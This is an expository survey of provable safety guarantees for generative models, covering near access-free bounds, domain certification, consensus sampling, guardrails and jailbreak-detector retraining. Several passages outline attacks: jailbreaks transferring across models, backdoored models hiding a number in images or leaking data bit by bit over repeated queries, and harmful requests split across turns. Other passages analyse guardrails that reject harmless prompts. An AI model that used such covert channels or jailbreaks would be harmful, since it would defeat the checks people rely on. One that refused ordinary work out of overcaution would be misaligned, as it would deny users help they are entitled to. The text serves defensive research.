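Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, introduced such a cap to prevent copying. Under US law, someone infringes a copyright only if they had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. A model trained on a novel may recite pages of it, which a model trained on everything except the novel could do only by extraordinary coincidence. Vyas and colleagues therefore require the deployed model to stay close to one that never had access to the work.

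For a protected work W, let safe_W be a model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work W, every prompt x and every reply y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_W(y | x).

The number k is measured in bits. Adding up both sides over all replies in some set E gives the event bound:

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_W(E | x).

If the safe model reproduces the work with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 10, the deployed model does so with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁰. The derivation is not specific to copyright, so E could be the set of harmful replies and the reference could be a model trained on data without them.

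The inequality holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker chose after studying p. But its right-hand side also depends on the prompt. If a user pastes in the whole work and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably provide one, and the bound then allows the same output from p. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable for copyright, since the user supplied the text. It is a serious gap for safety, because a jailbreak that works on the safe model makes the bound vacuous.

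Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, but two models are enough. The developer splits the training data into halves so that each work is in only one of them, and trains q₁ on one half and q₂ on the other. Whichever work one is worried about, one of the two models had no access to it. The deployed model gives each reply the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to one:

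p(y | x) = min{ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) } / Z(x).

Z(x), the sum of these minimums over all replies, measures how much the two models overlap on prompt x and equals one minus their total variation distance. The probability p(y | x) is at most 1/Z(x) times each model's probability of y, so the cap holds on prompt x with k = log₂(1/Z(x)).

Suppose that on some prompt each model outputs a memorized passage from its own half 50% of the time, and that the two models otherwise agree. Each passage has zero probability under the other model, so taking the minimum removes both passages from the combined model's output. The overlap is 0.5, and k is at most one bit.

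Sampling from the minimum is hard for long texts. A more practical algorithm, CP-k, draws replies from an ordinary model trained on all the data. It rejects any reply that is more than 2^k times as probable under this model as under either q₁ or q₂, and keeps drawing until one passes. If a share ν(x) of the draws pass, the cap rises from k to k + log₂(1/ν(x)) bits.

### How rescaling can undo the protection

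*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that the minimum of two models can still reproduce its training data word for word. The proof uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given that description, the model returns the stored work. On any other prompt, it behaves like an ordinary model that gives every text some positive probability.

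Suppose a work is in the first half of the data and someone types its description. Then q₁ gives the work a probability of 1 and every other text zero, while q₂ might give the work 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The minimum is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the work and zero for every other text, so rescaling gives the work a probability of 1.

This does not contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues. The overlap on this prompt is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so k is 332 bits and the bound is vacuous. The training method is contrived, but the weakness is general. A system that must always answer does so even on prompts where its models have almost no replies in common, and an attacker can search for such prompts. On these prompts, CP-k rejects nearly everything it draws, and Cohen notes that with his construction it may never stop.

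Having the system abstain after T rejected draws removes this weakness. On each draw, the probability of generating a given reply and accepting it is at most 2^k times the reference model's probability of that reply, so the probability of returning it within T draws is at most T·2^k times the reference model's. The developer's chosen limit T replaces the factor 1/ν(x), which an attacker can influence.

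### A guide that never sees the prompt

The other weakness, a reference model that falls for the same jailbreak, disappears if the reference model never reads the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this idea for services with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about health. Their system, VALID, has a capable main model L and a small guide model G, which they train only on text from the intended domain. Given a prompt x, it works as follows:

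1. Draw a reply y from L, and let N be its length in tokens.
2. Send y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).
3. Otherwise draw again, and decline to answer after T rejected draws.

The allowance in step 2 grows with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities compounds with each token. A fixed threshold that suited short replies would reject almost every long one.

Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system sends y. Then for every prompt x and every reply y,

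M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

We can prove this for any fixed x and y. If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), step 2 always rejects y, so M(y | x) is zero and the inequality holds. Otherwise, each draw produces y with probability L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The system makes at most T draws, so the chance that any of them produces y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x. An attacker who has the weights of both models and unlimited computing power still cannot exceed it.

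With k = 3 bits and T = 1, suppose the main model gives each token of an off-topic 50-token reply a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.01. The ratio is 10 per token, or 3.32 bits. This exceeds k, so the system rejects the reply. An on-topic reply with a probability of 0.1 per token under the main model and 0.05 under the guide has a ratio of one bit per token, so it passes.

Another prompt might still get the off-topic reply through, but only if the main model's probability is 0.08 per token or less on average, since 2³ · 0.01 = 0.08. The probability of the whole reply is then at most 0.08⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁵. Attackers normally look for a prompt that makes the reply they want more likely, but this system rejects the reply if the prompt raises its probability above that limit.

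### From one reply to all harmful replies

Few attackers need one exact wording. Let F be a set of forbidden replies that are N tokens long. Adding up the bound over F gives

M(F | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the probability that the guide writes any reply in F. In the example, the bound says something only if G(F) is below 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

Suppose the attacker would accept any of w different tokens at each of the 50 positions, and each of these tokens has a probability of 0.01 under the guide. There are then w⁵⁰ acceptable replies, and their total probability is at most (0.08 · w)⁵⁰. This bound is about one in 70,000 for w = 10, but about 7 for w = 13, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

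The guide does not take the prompt as input, so G(F) is a single number that a developer could estimate by sampling from the guide. If a billion samples contained no forbidden reply, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that G(F) is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With k = 3 and T = 1, this keeps the bound below 1 only for replies of up to nine tokens.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over F is intractable. They instead certify the worst single reply by computing the largest value of the bound over a finite collection of off-topic texts. They estimate that a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But this bound applies to each reply separately, so if the collection held 10,000 replies and each reached the limit, the service could send about 3,000 of them a year. The full set of forbidden replies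 is also far larger than any collection.

### Tests in three narrow domains

Emde and colleagues built the system for three domains.

| Intended domain | Main model | Size of the guide | Off-topic texts for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews and an old Bible text, among others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same, plus news on other subjects |
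| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

When k was set so that each system rejected 10% of the texts in its domain, 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ for each of the three domains. In the medical domain, the bound for the median off-topic text was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the main model gave that text after an ordinary prompt. A looser k of 5.35 best separated the two kinds of text in that domain, rejecting 99% of the off-topic texts and only 1% of the in-domain ones.

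The bound is weakest for short texts because it multiplies fewer small factors. With the example's numbers, a three-token reply has a bound of 0.05%. This probably helps explain why a certificate for the worst text is so much weaker than the typical bound. The system had to reject 15% of good answers to get the bound for the worst medical case down to 10⁻⁵.

The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a test with questions about medical research. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if the main model chose the right option and the system would also have accepted the test's reference answer. The scores therefore don't measure how often the system would reject answers in the main model's own words.

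This guarantee keeps a service on topic but not necessarily safe. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide often cannot distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings. A safe dose and a lethal one may differ by a single digit, and both look like medical text. Because the guide doesn't use the question, it can also pass an answer that makes sense only for a different question. Their example is a tax adviser whose reply "Once a year" suits a question about tax reports but not one about showers.

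A general-purpose assistant has no narrow domain, so a guide trained on everything it may properly say would learn a lot of chemistry, medicine and computer security, and would assign a fair probability to many harmful replies.

### Agreement among several models

Reference models that read the prompt can be much more capable, but any one of them might be unsafe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore use several. They assume that s out of K models are safe on the given prompt, without knowing which. In each round the algorithm does the following:

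1. Pick one of the K models at random and draw a reply y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the K models gives to y.
3. Send y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all K.

If R rounds pass without a reply, the system abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. On some prompt, the unsafe model gives a certain harmful reply 30% of the time, and the safe ones give it 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. A randomly chosen model produces this reply with probability 10.1%, the average of the three probabilities. Step 3 then sends it with probability 0.15/10.1, about 1.5%. The chance that a round ends with this reply is the product, 0.15%, which is the average of the two safe models' probabilities. It would still be 0.15% if the unsafe model gave the reply every time.

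The same cancellation proves the theorem. In any round, the chance of sending y is the average over all K models, from step 1, times the ratio in step 3, which leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds it is at most R · g(y). Let U be any set of unsafe replies, and consider the s models with the lowest total probability of U. For each reply, the s smallest probabilities average no more than those of these particular s models. Adding up over U gives

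risk of the system ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models on this prompt).

The proof works for every set U at once, so no person or program has to recognize an unsafe reply. This is the method's main advantage over a filter. Kalai and colleagues designed it for harms that inspection may miss, such as a security flaw hidden in a long program or a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture.

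Let Z be the chance that a given round sends a reply, which is the sum of g(y) over all replies. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If a majority of the models are safe, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. For two safe models out of three with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million on the prompt, the system's risk after 44 rounds is at most 44 in a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no procedure can abstain less without a worse guarantee relative to the safe models.

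At s = 1, the rule uses the smallest probability that any model assigns to each output. The risk bound then holds if just one model is safe, but an unsafe model can make the system abstain every time by assigning zero probability to every output the others could produce. The next section takes the same kind of minimum over a set of plausible models that keep learning.

In a small test with the image model Janus-Pro-7B, two sources generated ordinary pictures and a third hid a 20-digit number in each of its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, though with so few prompts the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. For that case, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 50% for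 one round and 6% for four, which fits the results. Models from different developers would overlap much less.

### Models that fail together or seldom agree

The bound on risk is useful only if s models are safe on the attacker's prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks. To get past the consensus, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas a jailbreak found on one model often works on others.

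The suffixes that Jain and colleagues transferred to Falcon, MPT and ChatGLM succeeded in 70%, 12% and 4% of cases. If someone ran consensus sampling on these three models with s = 2, the average risk of the two most resistant would be 8%, and with ten rounds the theorem would guarantee only that the risk is at most 80%. The true risk could be much lower, because the models would also have to give similar probabilities to the same harmful wording.

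The other difficulty is that two good models' distributions over complete replies may overlap very little, because the models can word the same content differently and small differences accumulate over a long reply. One measure of the difference between two distributions p and q is the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ √(p · q). If this distance is 0.02 at every token, whatever came before, the overlap between the two models' complete replies of N tokens is at most 0.98^N, which is 13% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 500.

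If a third, unsafe model gives zero probability to every output the two safe models would produce, Z is half the overlap, or 0.002% for 500 tokens. The system would need about 50,000 rounds to answer even two-thirds of the time, and its risk could then be 50,000 times that of the safe models. With fewer rounds, it would abstain too often to be useful to ordinary users, though a jailbreaker may not care.

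Real models may do better than this calculation suggests. Kalai and colleagues point out that once a text follows a convention, such as a style of punctuation, any good model is likely to continue it. Still, they report that Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap in experiments, even between language models trained by the same method.

Too little overlap is less of a problem for short answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap but leave testing them to future work. For example, several large models could each write a brief hint for the same small, trusted model, which would then write the reply, so the distributions would differ only because of the hints.

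### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected replies with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of them, it adds up the K − s largest probabilities that the models gave, and it sends the reply with the highest total. The paper bounds the risk by

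R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this last step picks an unsafe reply. It treats the second term as negligible, but that is true only if R is much larger than 1/Z. With Z at 0.002% and 100 rounds, (1 − Z)^R is 99.8%, so the bound is hardly below ρ, which could be close to 1. The last step may even favour an attacker, since an unsafe model can raise the total for a harmful reply by giving it a probability near 1.

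The experiments simulated safe models using output probabilities from three Qwen models on two collections of harmful requests, and unsafe models using altered versions of those probabilities. The paper counts replies by the kind of model that produced them, not by their content. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Method | Replies from safe models | Abstentions | Replies from unsafe models |
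|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, unsafe models collude | 68% | 0% | 32% |

A larger share of the variant's replies come from safe models, which the paper presents as a fivefold improvement in safety on average. But the variant also doubles the number of replies from unsafe models in both settings. Since abstentions harm nobody, this makes it worse for a service where attackers are a concern.

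### Sampling the replies to one prompt

The bounds for near access-free models and for consensus sampling both need to know how risky the reference models are on the prompt in question. For a single prompt, ordinary statistics can supply this number. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, draw n replies to a fixed prompt, have a program or a person label each as harmful or harmless, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval like the one used earlier for filters. If none of the n replies is harmful, the upper end of the interval is

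1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. To certify a harm probability of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, one needs about 36,900 harmless replies in a row. A one-sided bound would need about 30,000.

If two safe models each pass this test on a prompt, consensus sampling with ten rounds has a risk of at most one in a thousand on that prompt. The certificate does not cover any other prompt, even one that differs by a single character.

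The test makes more sense before release, when developers can label replies slowly and carefully, and for prompts they already know to be important. A service could also run it on each prompt as it arrives, which would cover whatever an attacker sends, but it would have to generate and label 36,900 replies to send one. If it trusts its labels enough to rely on the test, it could simply label the reply it is about to send.

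Nazeri and colleagues also compute lower bounds on the harm probability, which need no confidence level. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the model's token probabilities determine the exact probability of each branch. The algorithm uses the model's internal activity to pick the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true harm probability is at least this total, even if the search is poorly guided.

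For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, both methods had a budget of 1,000 tokens, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. Random sampling found no harmful replies, which showed only that the harm probability was between 0 and 5.2%. The search proved that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Such a lower bound can disprove a claim that a model is safe, though it can't certify safety. Here, it would disprove a developer's claim that the harm probability for this prompt was below one in ten million. Random sampling would have needed millions of replies to do the same.

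### Many replies to the same person

All the bounds so far concern a single reply, but someone who keeps asking can accumulate what each reply reveals. For consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per query. One can reproduce the system's behaviour exactly by first drawing R replies from the safe models alone, then letting the unsafe models influence only which of these the system sends, or whether it abstains. The unsafe models therefore affect only a choice among R + 1 options.

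With 44 rounds, this comes to about 5.5 bits per reply. A 20-digit number, like those hidden in the pictures, has 67 bits, so an unsafe model could reveal it over 13 replies without violating the bound.

Cohen proves that near access-free models have the same problem, even if k is tiny and the same for every prompt. In his construction, the safe model ignores the prompt and answers with a fair coin flip, so it cannot reveal anything. The deployed model answers prompt number j with a coin slightly biased towards the j-th bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the coin can show the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the prompt about 1,800 times and takes the majority answer has at least a 99% chance of getting that bit right. The user can recover the whole training set by doing this for every position, with enough repetitions for each.

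Before that proof, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi had attacked CP-k in practice by sending repeated requests to an image generator. Cohen considers their results good evidence that CP-k may not prevent infringement, although they did not implement it exactly as published.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful conversations. If each reply is at most 2^k times as probable as under the reference model, a conversation with 100 replies is at most 2^(100k) times as probable, or 2³⁰⁰ times at 3 bits per reply. An attacker can also divide a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, as in the four-turn attacks described earlier. If the reference model readily answers each part, even a very small k does not help. To cover such an attack, the forbidden set would have to contain whole conversations, and the system would have to keep a running total of the bits over all its replies to a user.

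Cohen offers another definition, which covers any number of prompts. It compares what users produce with what they would have produced in a "clean room", using a model trained without the work in question. He proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any single training item can change the model, meets this definition if no protected work appears in more than one item. The chance of copying is then at most about

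e^ε · β · N,

where ε here is the privacy parameter, N is the number of protected works in the data and β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a β of one in a billion, this comes to 3%. But the guarantee depends on β being small, which is reasonable for a careful writer who wants to avoid copying. An attacker who is trying to extract something gives no such assurance.

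## Guarantees for any sequence of prompts, if learning continues

If a model keeps learning and someone reveals the correct reply after each prompt, its total error can be bounded over any sequence of prompts. The bound holds even if an attacker studies the current model before choosing each prompt. Unlike guarantees against smoothed adversaries, it needs no cap on the density ratio.

The simplest example is a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. The filter starts with a list of candidate rules whose weights add up to one, including the correct rule, which has weight w. It gives each prompt the label with more weight among the remaining rules. Someone then reveals the true label, and the filter deletes every rule that got it wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the filter never deletes the correct rule, so it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If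 w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, however many prompts the attacker sends.

### The mixture bound

A chatbot needs a policy, which gives a probability to every reply to every prompt. Let μ be the true policy, the one that produces the correct replies. The learner doesn't know μ, but it has a list of candidate policies ν with prior weights w_ν that add up to one. It predicts with their Bayesian mixture ξ, which gives a sequence of replies y₁, y₂, … to prompts x₁, x₂, … the probability

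ξ(y₁ y₂ …) = Σ w_ν · ν(y₁ | x₁) · ν(y₂ | x₂) · …

After each prompt, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by the probability the policy assigned to the correct reply, then rescales the weights.

As in the earlier mixture of good and bad text, ξ is at least as large as its term for the true policy, w · μ(y₁ y₂ …), where w is that policy's weight, so

ln [ μ(y₁ y₂ …) / ξ(y₁ y₂ …) ] ≤ ln(1/w)

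for all prompts and replies. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from the same inequality. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the left-hand side splits into one term per prompt. Averaged over correct replies drawn from μ, the term for prompt t is the KL divergence of the learner's prediction from the true policy on that prompt, KL_t. Hence

E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + … ] ≤ ln(1/w).

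This derivation does not use the probabilities of the prompts, so the attacker may choose each prompt by any rule based on the past, including all earlier replies and the learner's current weights.

With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the total is at most 693 nats over any number of prompts. If the learner assigns 10% probability to replies that the true policy never gives, its KL divergence on that prompt is at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The expected number of such prompts is therefore at most 693/0.105, or about 6,600.

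| Probability given to replies the true policy never gives | Expected number of such prompts, at most |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 69,000 |
| 10% or more | 6,600 |
| 50% or more | 1,000 |
| 99% or more | 150 |

A system that samples its replies from the mixture sends, on average, at most 693 forbidden replies over its lifetime. This bound does not depend on how probable the prompts are under D, so it holds for a suffix with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as well as for a common question.

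The result goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proved a version for any computable distribution in 1978, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts. In his version, the weight of a hypothesis halves with every bit added to its shortest description, so ln(1/w) is essentially the description length L(h) from the compression bound, multiplied by ln 2. If the true policy took as many bits to describe as 7 billion weights at 2 bits each, the limit would be 9.7 billion nats. The learner could then make the 10% error on about 92 billion prompts, or three months of traffic at a billion prompts a day.

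### What the bound needs

The true policy must be among the candidates. If it isn't, the derivation still shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any candidate ν by at most ln(1/w_ν), but ν may keep making errors. A candidate with an extra 0.01 nats of loss per prompt accumulates 10,000 extra nats over a million prompts.

The feedback must also cover the attacker's own prompts, because correct replies to ordinary users do not necessarily fix an error that only the attacker triggers. Random audits would help. If people supply the correct reply to 1% of all prompts, picked at random after the attacker has sent them, the limit on the total rises a hundredfold, to 69,300 nats. If people instead check only the prompts that look suspicious, there is no limit, because an error that never looks suspicious can recur forever.

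Finally, the learner must keep updating. A frozen model that gives a forbidden reply to a prompt 10% of the time will keep doing so at that rate, and a million repetitions of the prompt add up to 105,000 nats. Li and Teng describe how a language model with fixed weights can still adapt to the text in its context. A correction may therefore work within a conversation, but a new conversation starts without it.

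Delay weakens the bound in a similar way. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) discusses delayed prediction as one extension of the theory. If the learner updates once a day, using correct replies to all of that day's prompts, the derivation limits the number of bad days instead of bad prompts. In the example, the system could give forbidden replies to 10% of prompts on 6,600 days, a total of 18 years.

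Even if all the conditions hold, the bound limits only the number of errors, not when they occur or how much harm they do. A system may answer a billion prompts perfectly and make all its errors afterward, if those prompts never distinguished the true policy from the alternatives. Every error also counts equally, whether the output is an insult or usable instructions for a weapon.

### When training only approximates the mixture

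Nobody can compute the mixture over a rich class of policies, because that would mean running every one of them. Training a network on log loss over text from many sources gives an approximation. Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee survives if the trained predictor is within a KL divergence of η from the mixture. In an environment with prior weight w, they bound its total error by a constant times

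log(1/w) + η/w,

and they prove that the second term is unavoidable. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and η at one in a million, η/w is about 10²⁹⁵.

The worst case is a predictor that matches the mixture except after an opening that is very rare under the mixture but certain in one environment. After that opening, the predictor gives every outcome equal probability for a long time. It has the same error as the doctored model with a single bad suffix, and the division by w is another form of the earlier division by a prompt's probability.

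The extra error is about η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights. If no environment becomes more than C times as common as in training, the error grows by at most a constant times log C + Cη. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for rare but important kinds of task. The bound does not help against an attacker who can pick the environment, because C may then be as large as 1/w.

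### Asking a person when the candidates disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with the feedback problem by letting the learner decide when to ask. (This is a different Cohen from the author of the clean-room definition.) Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as an employee who answers clients. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
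2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. Pick an action with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, let the demonstrator act.
4. If the demonstrator acted, update the weights.

Suppose two models remain, and on some prompt one refuses 90% of the time and the other 60%. The learner gives each response the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it refuses 60% of the time and answers 10% of the time. It asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. Consensus sampling uses the same kind of minimum when only one model is assumed to be trustworthy, but its models are fixed and it abstains when they disagree.

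If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action. With probability θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead. The total probability of any action, whichever of them takes it, is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted, and an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. The argument assumes nothing about the environment, which includes the attacker.

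Two theorems make this useful. The true model stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w. And the learner asks less and less often, since

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ S, where S = (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Even when the sum of cubes is bounded, the learner can ask an unlimited number of questions. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, but the learner would ask roughly 2,000 questions in a million steps.

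A further theorem covers whole histories. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator always acted. Apart from a smaller correction term, the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model is among those kept is at most

t² · S / [ ln( t² · S / 27p ) ]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Once p is small enough, squaring it only divides the bound by about eight. The theorem also requires that nothing in the environment depends on whether the learner or the demonstrator chose an action. An attacker who notices and reacts to a delay whenever a person steps in violates this condition.

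In the toy experiment, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. Each restaurant recommendation has four yes-or-no features, and she says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. There are 3¹², or about 531,000, possible demonstrators. A client quits once the recommendations fit someone else's taste at least 100 times better. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients request a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so the learner needed help with about 4% of requests.

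The theorems guarantee nothing close to this performance. The experiment had 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If every model started with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can never exceed 32,768. For the bound on bad events to fall below 1, p would need more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, S exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰, compared with 693 nats for the full mixture. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first. If many wrong models make confident predictions that fail during that period, the true model's weight rises quickly and can then replace w. They also leave open what happens if no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. If a jailbreak fools the demonstrator, the learner gets a bad example to imitate.

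### Bounding the harm from one reply

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. The candidates are now theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm in a given context. One theory is correct, but it is not known which. Relying on the average of their probabilities is risky if the correct theory is in the minority, but the highest probability given by any plausible theory is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

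If the observations are i.i.d., the weight of the true theory approaches 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the one given by the theory that maximizes

(current weight) × (probability of harm).

The theorem does not tell a developer how many observations are enough.

Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never dominate, but its weight is unlikely to collapse. The reciprocal of that weight does not increase on average, so with probability at least 1 − δ the weight never falls below δ · w. Bengio and colleagues then keep a set of theories by the rule from step 1 above, with α below δ · w. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every context x,

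true probability of harm in x ≤ highest probability of harm in x under any kept theory.

The words "for every context" are the ones missing from ordinary generalization bounds.

For example, suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and give probabilities of 0.1%, 20% and 90% that some action causes harm. The weighted average is 2.8%, so a guardrail that uses the average and rejects anything above 5% would allow the action. With α at 0.02, the cautious guardrail keeps the first two theories and rejects the action because the second gives a 20% probability of harm.

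Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories of how they pay. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. It rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. If all 1,024 theories start with equal weight, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, well into the cautious range. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that were harmful half the time.

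Overcaution would be far worse for language. Suppose w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the candidates include theories with exceptions, such as one that matches the truth except that it predicts harm after a particular 20-token prompt. Naming the prompt takes 332 bits, so this theory has about 2⁻³³² times the weight of the true one until someone observes what happens after that prompt. That is far above α, so if the true theory has most of the weight, the guardrail keeps this theory and rejects the prompt. It would do the same for nearly every new question of up to several dozen tokens, even harmless ones. The imitation learner would likewise ask its demonstrator about nearly all of them. The mixture avoids this problem because it gives the exception a weight of only 2⁻³³². A developer could leave such theories out, but then the guarantee fails if the true theory has an exception.

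Overcaution is the first of six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list. They need efficient ways to estimate the theories' weights and to find the most pessimistic plausible theory while the system is running. Complete theories of the world are too large to handle, so they would like bounds that work with partial ones. They also need a way to turn safety rules written in ordinary language into events with probabilities. The last problem is that neural networks would have to estimate all these quantities, and an attacker, or the agent itself, could look for inputs on which the estimates are wrong. In a rare environment, such errors can be as large as Li and Teng's η/w term, even if they are small on average.

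### Retraining safeguards after a jailbreak

Companies update their safeguards when they learn of new jailbreaks, though they do not run Bayesian mixtures over policies. The evidence suggests that these updates help a lot, under conditions that only partly match those of the theorems.

A jailbreak detector that is never retrained misses more jailbreaks over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts for *JailbreaksOverTime*, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

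The weekly retraining used the detector's own labels, so it involved no correct feedback after the first month. It worked because handwritten jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues say it fails on completely new kinds of attack. They also assume attackers do not try to evade the detector. Their second method, which comes closer to real feedback, separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, combines the jailbreak with requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model complies. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some optimized suffixes that the retrained detector missed.

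Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that a patch may need only one example of each attack strategy. They took one successful example of each of six strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and trained an input filter on them. Attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. Without the variations, the filter let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with them. But the altered versions were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the new filter. They also assumed that the developer detects successful jailbreaks after the fact.

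*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter used commercially by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When the company confirms a new threat, a largely automatic process generates about 4,000 training examples and retrains the filter on everything collected so far. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

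Time is counted only from confirmation, which requires at least 30 examples, so a new attack may succeed many times before then. "Dealt with" means that the new filter passed a test on that threat, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the human check because it makes it harder for attackers to feed the process bad data. The system does not yet handle conversations of several turns.

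*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests the defense that most closely matches the theorems, using attackers who adapt. After each task, a judge reviews what happened. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a general rule against that kind of failure. It adds relevant rules to its instructions for later tasks and does not retrain the model. The table shows how often two adaptive attacks succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark.

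| Model and attack | No defense | Best fixed defense | Defense that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
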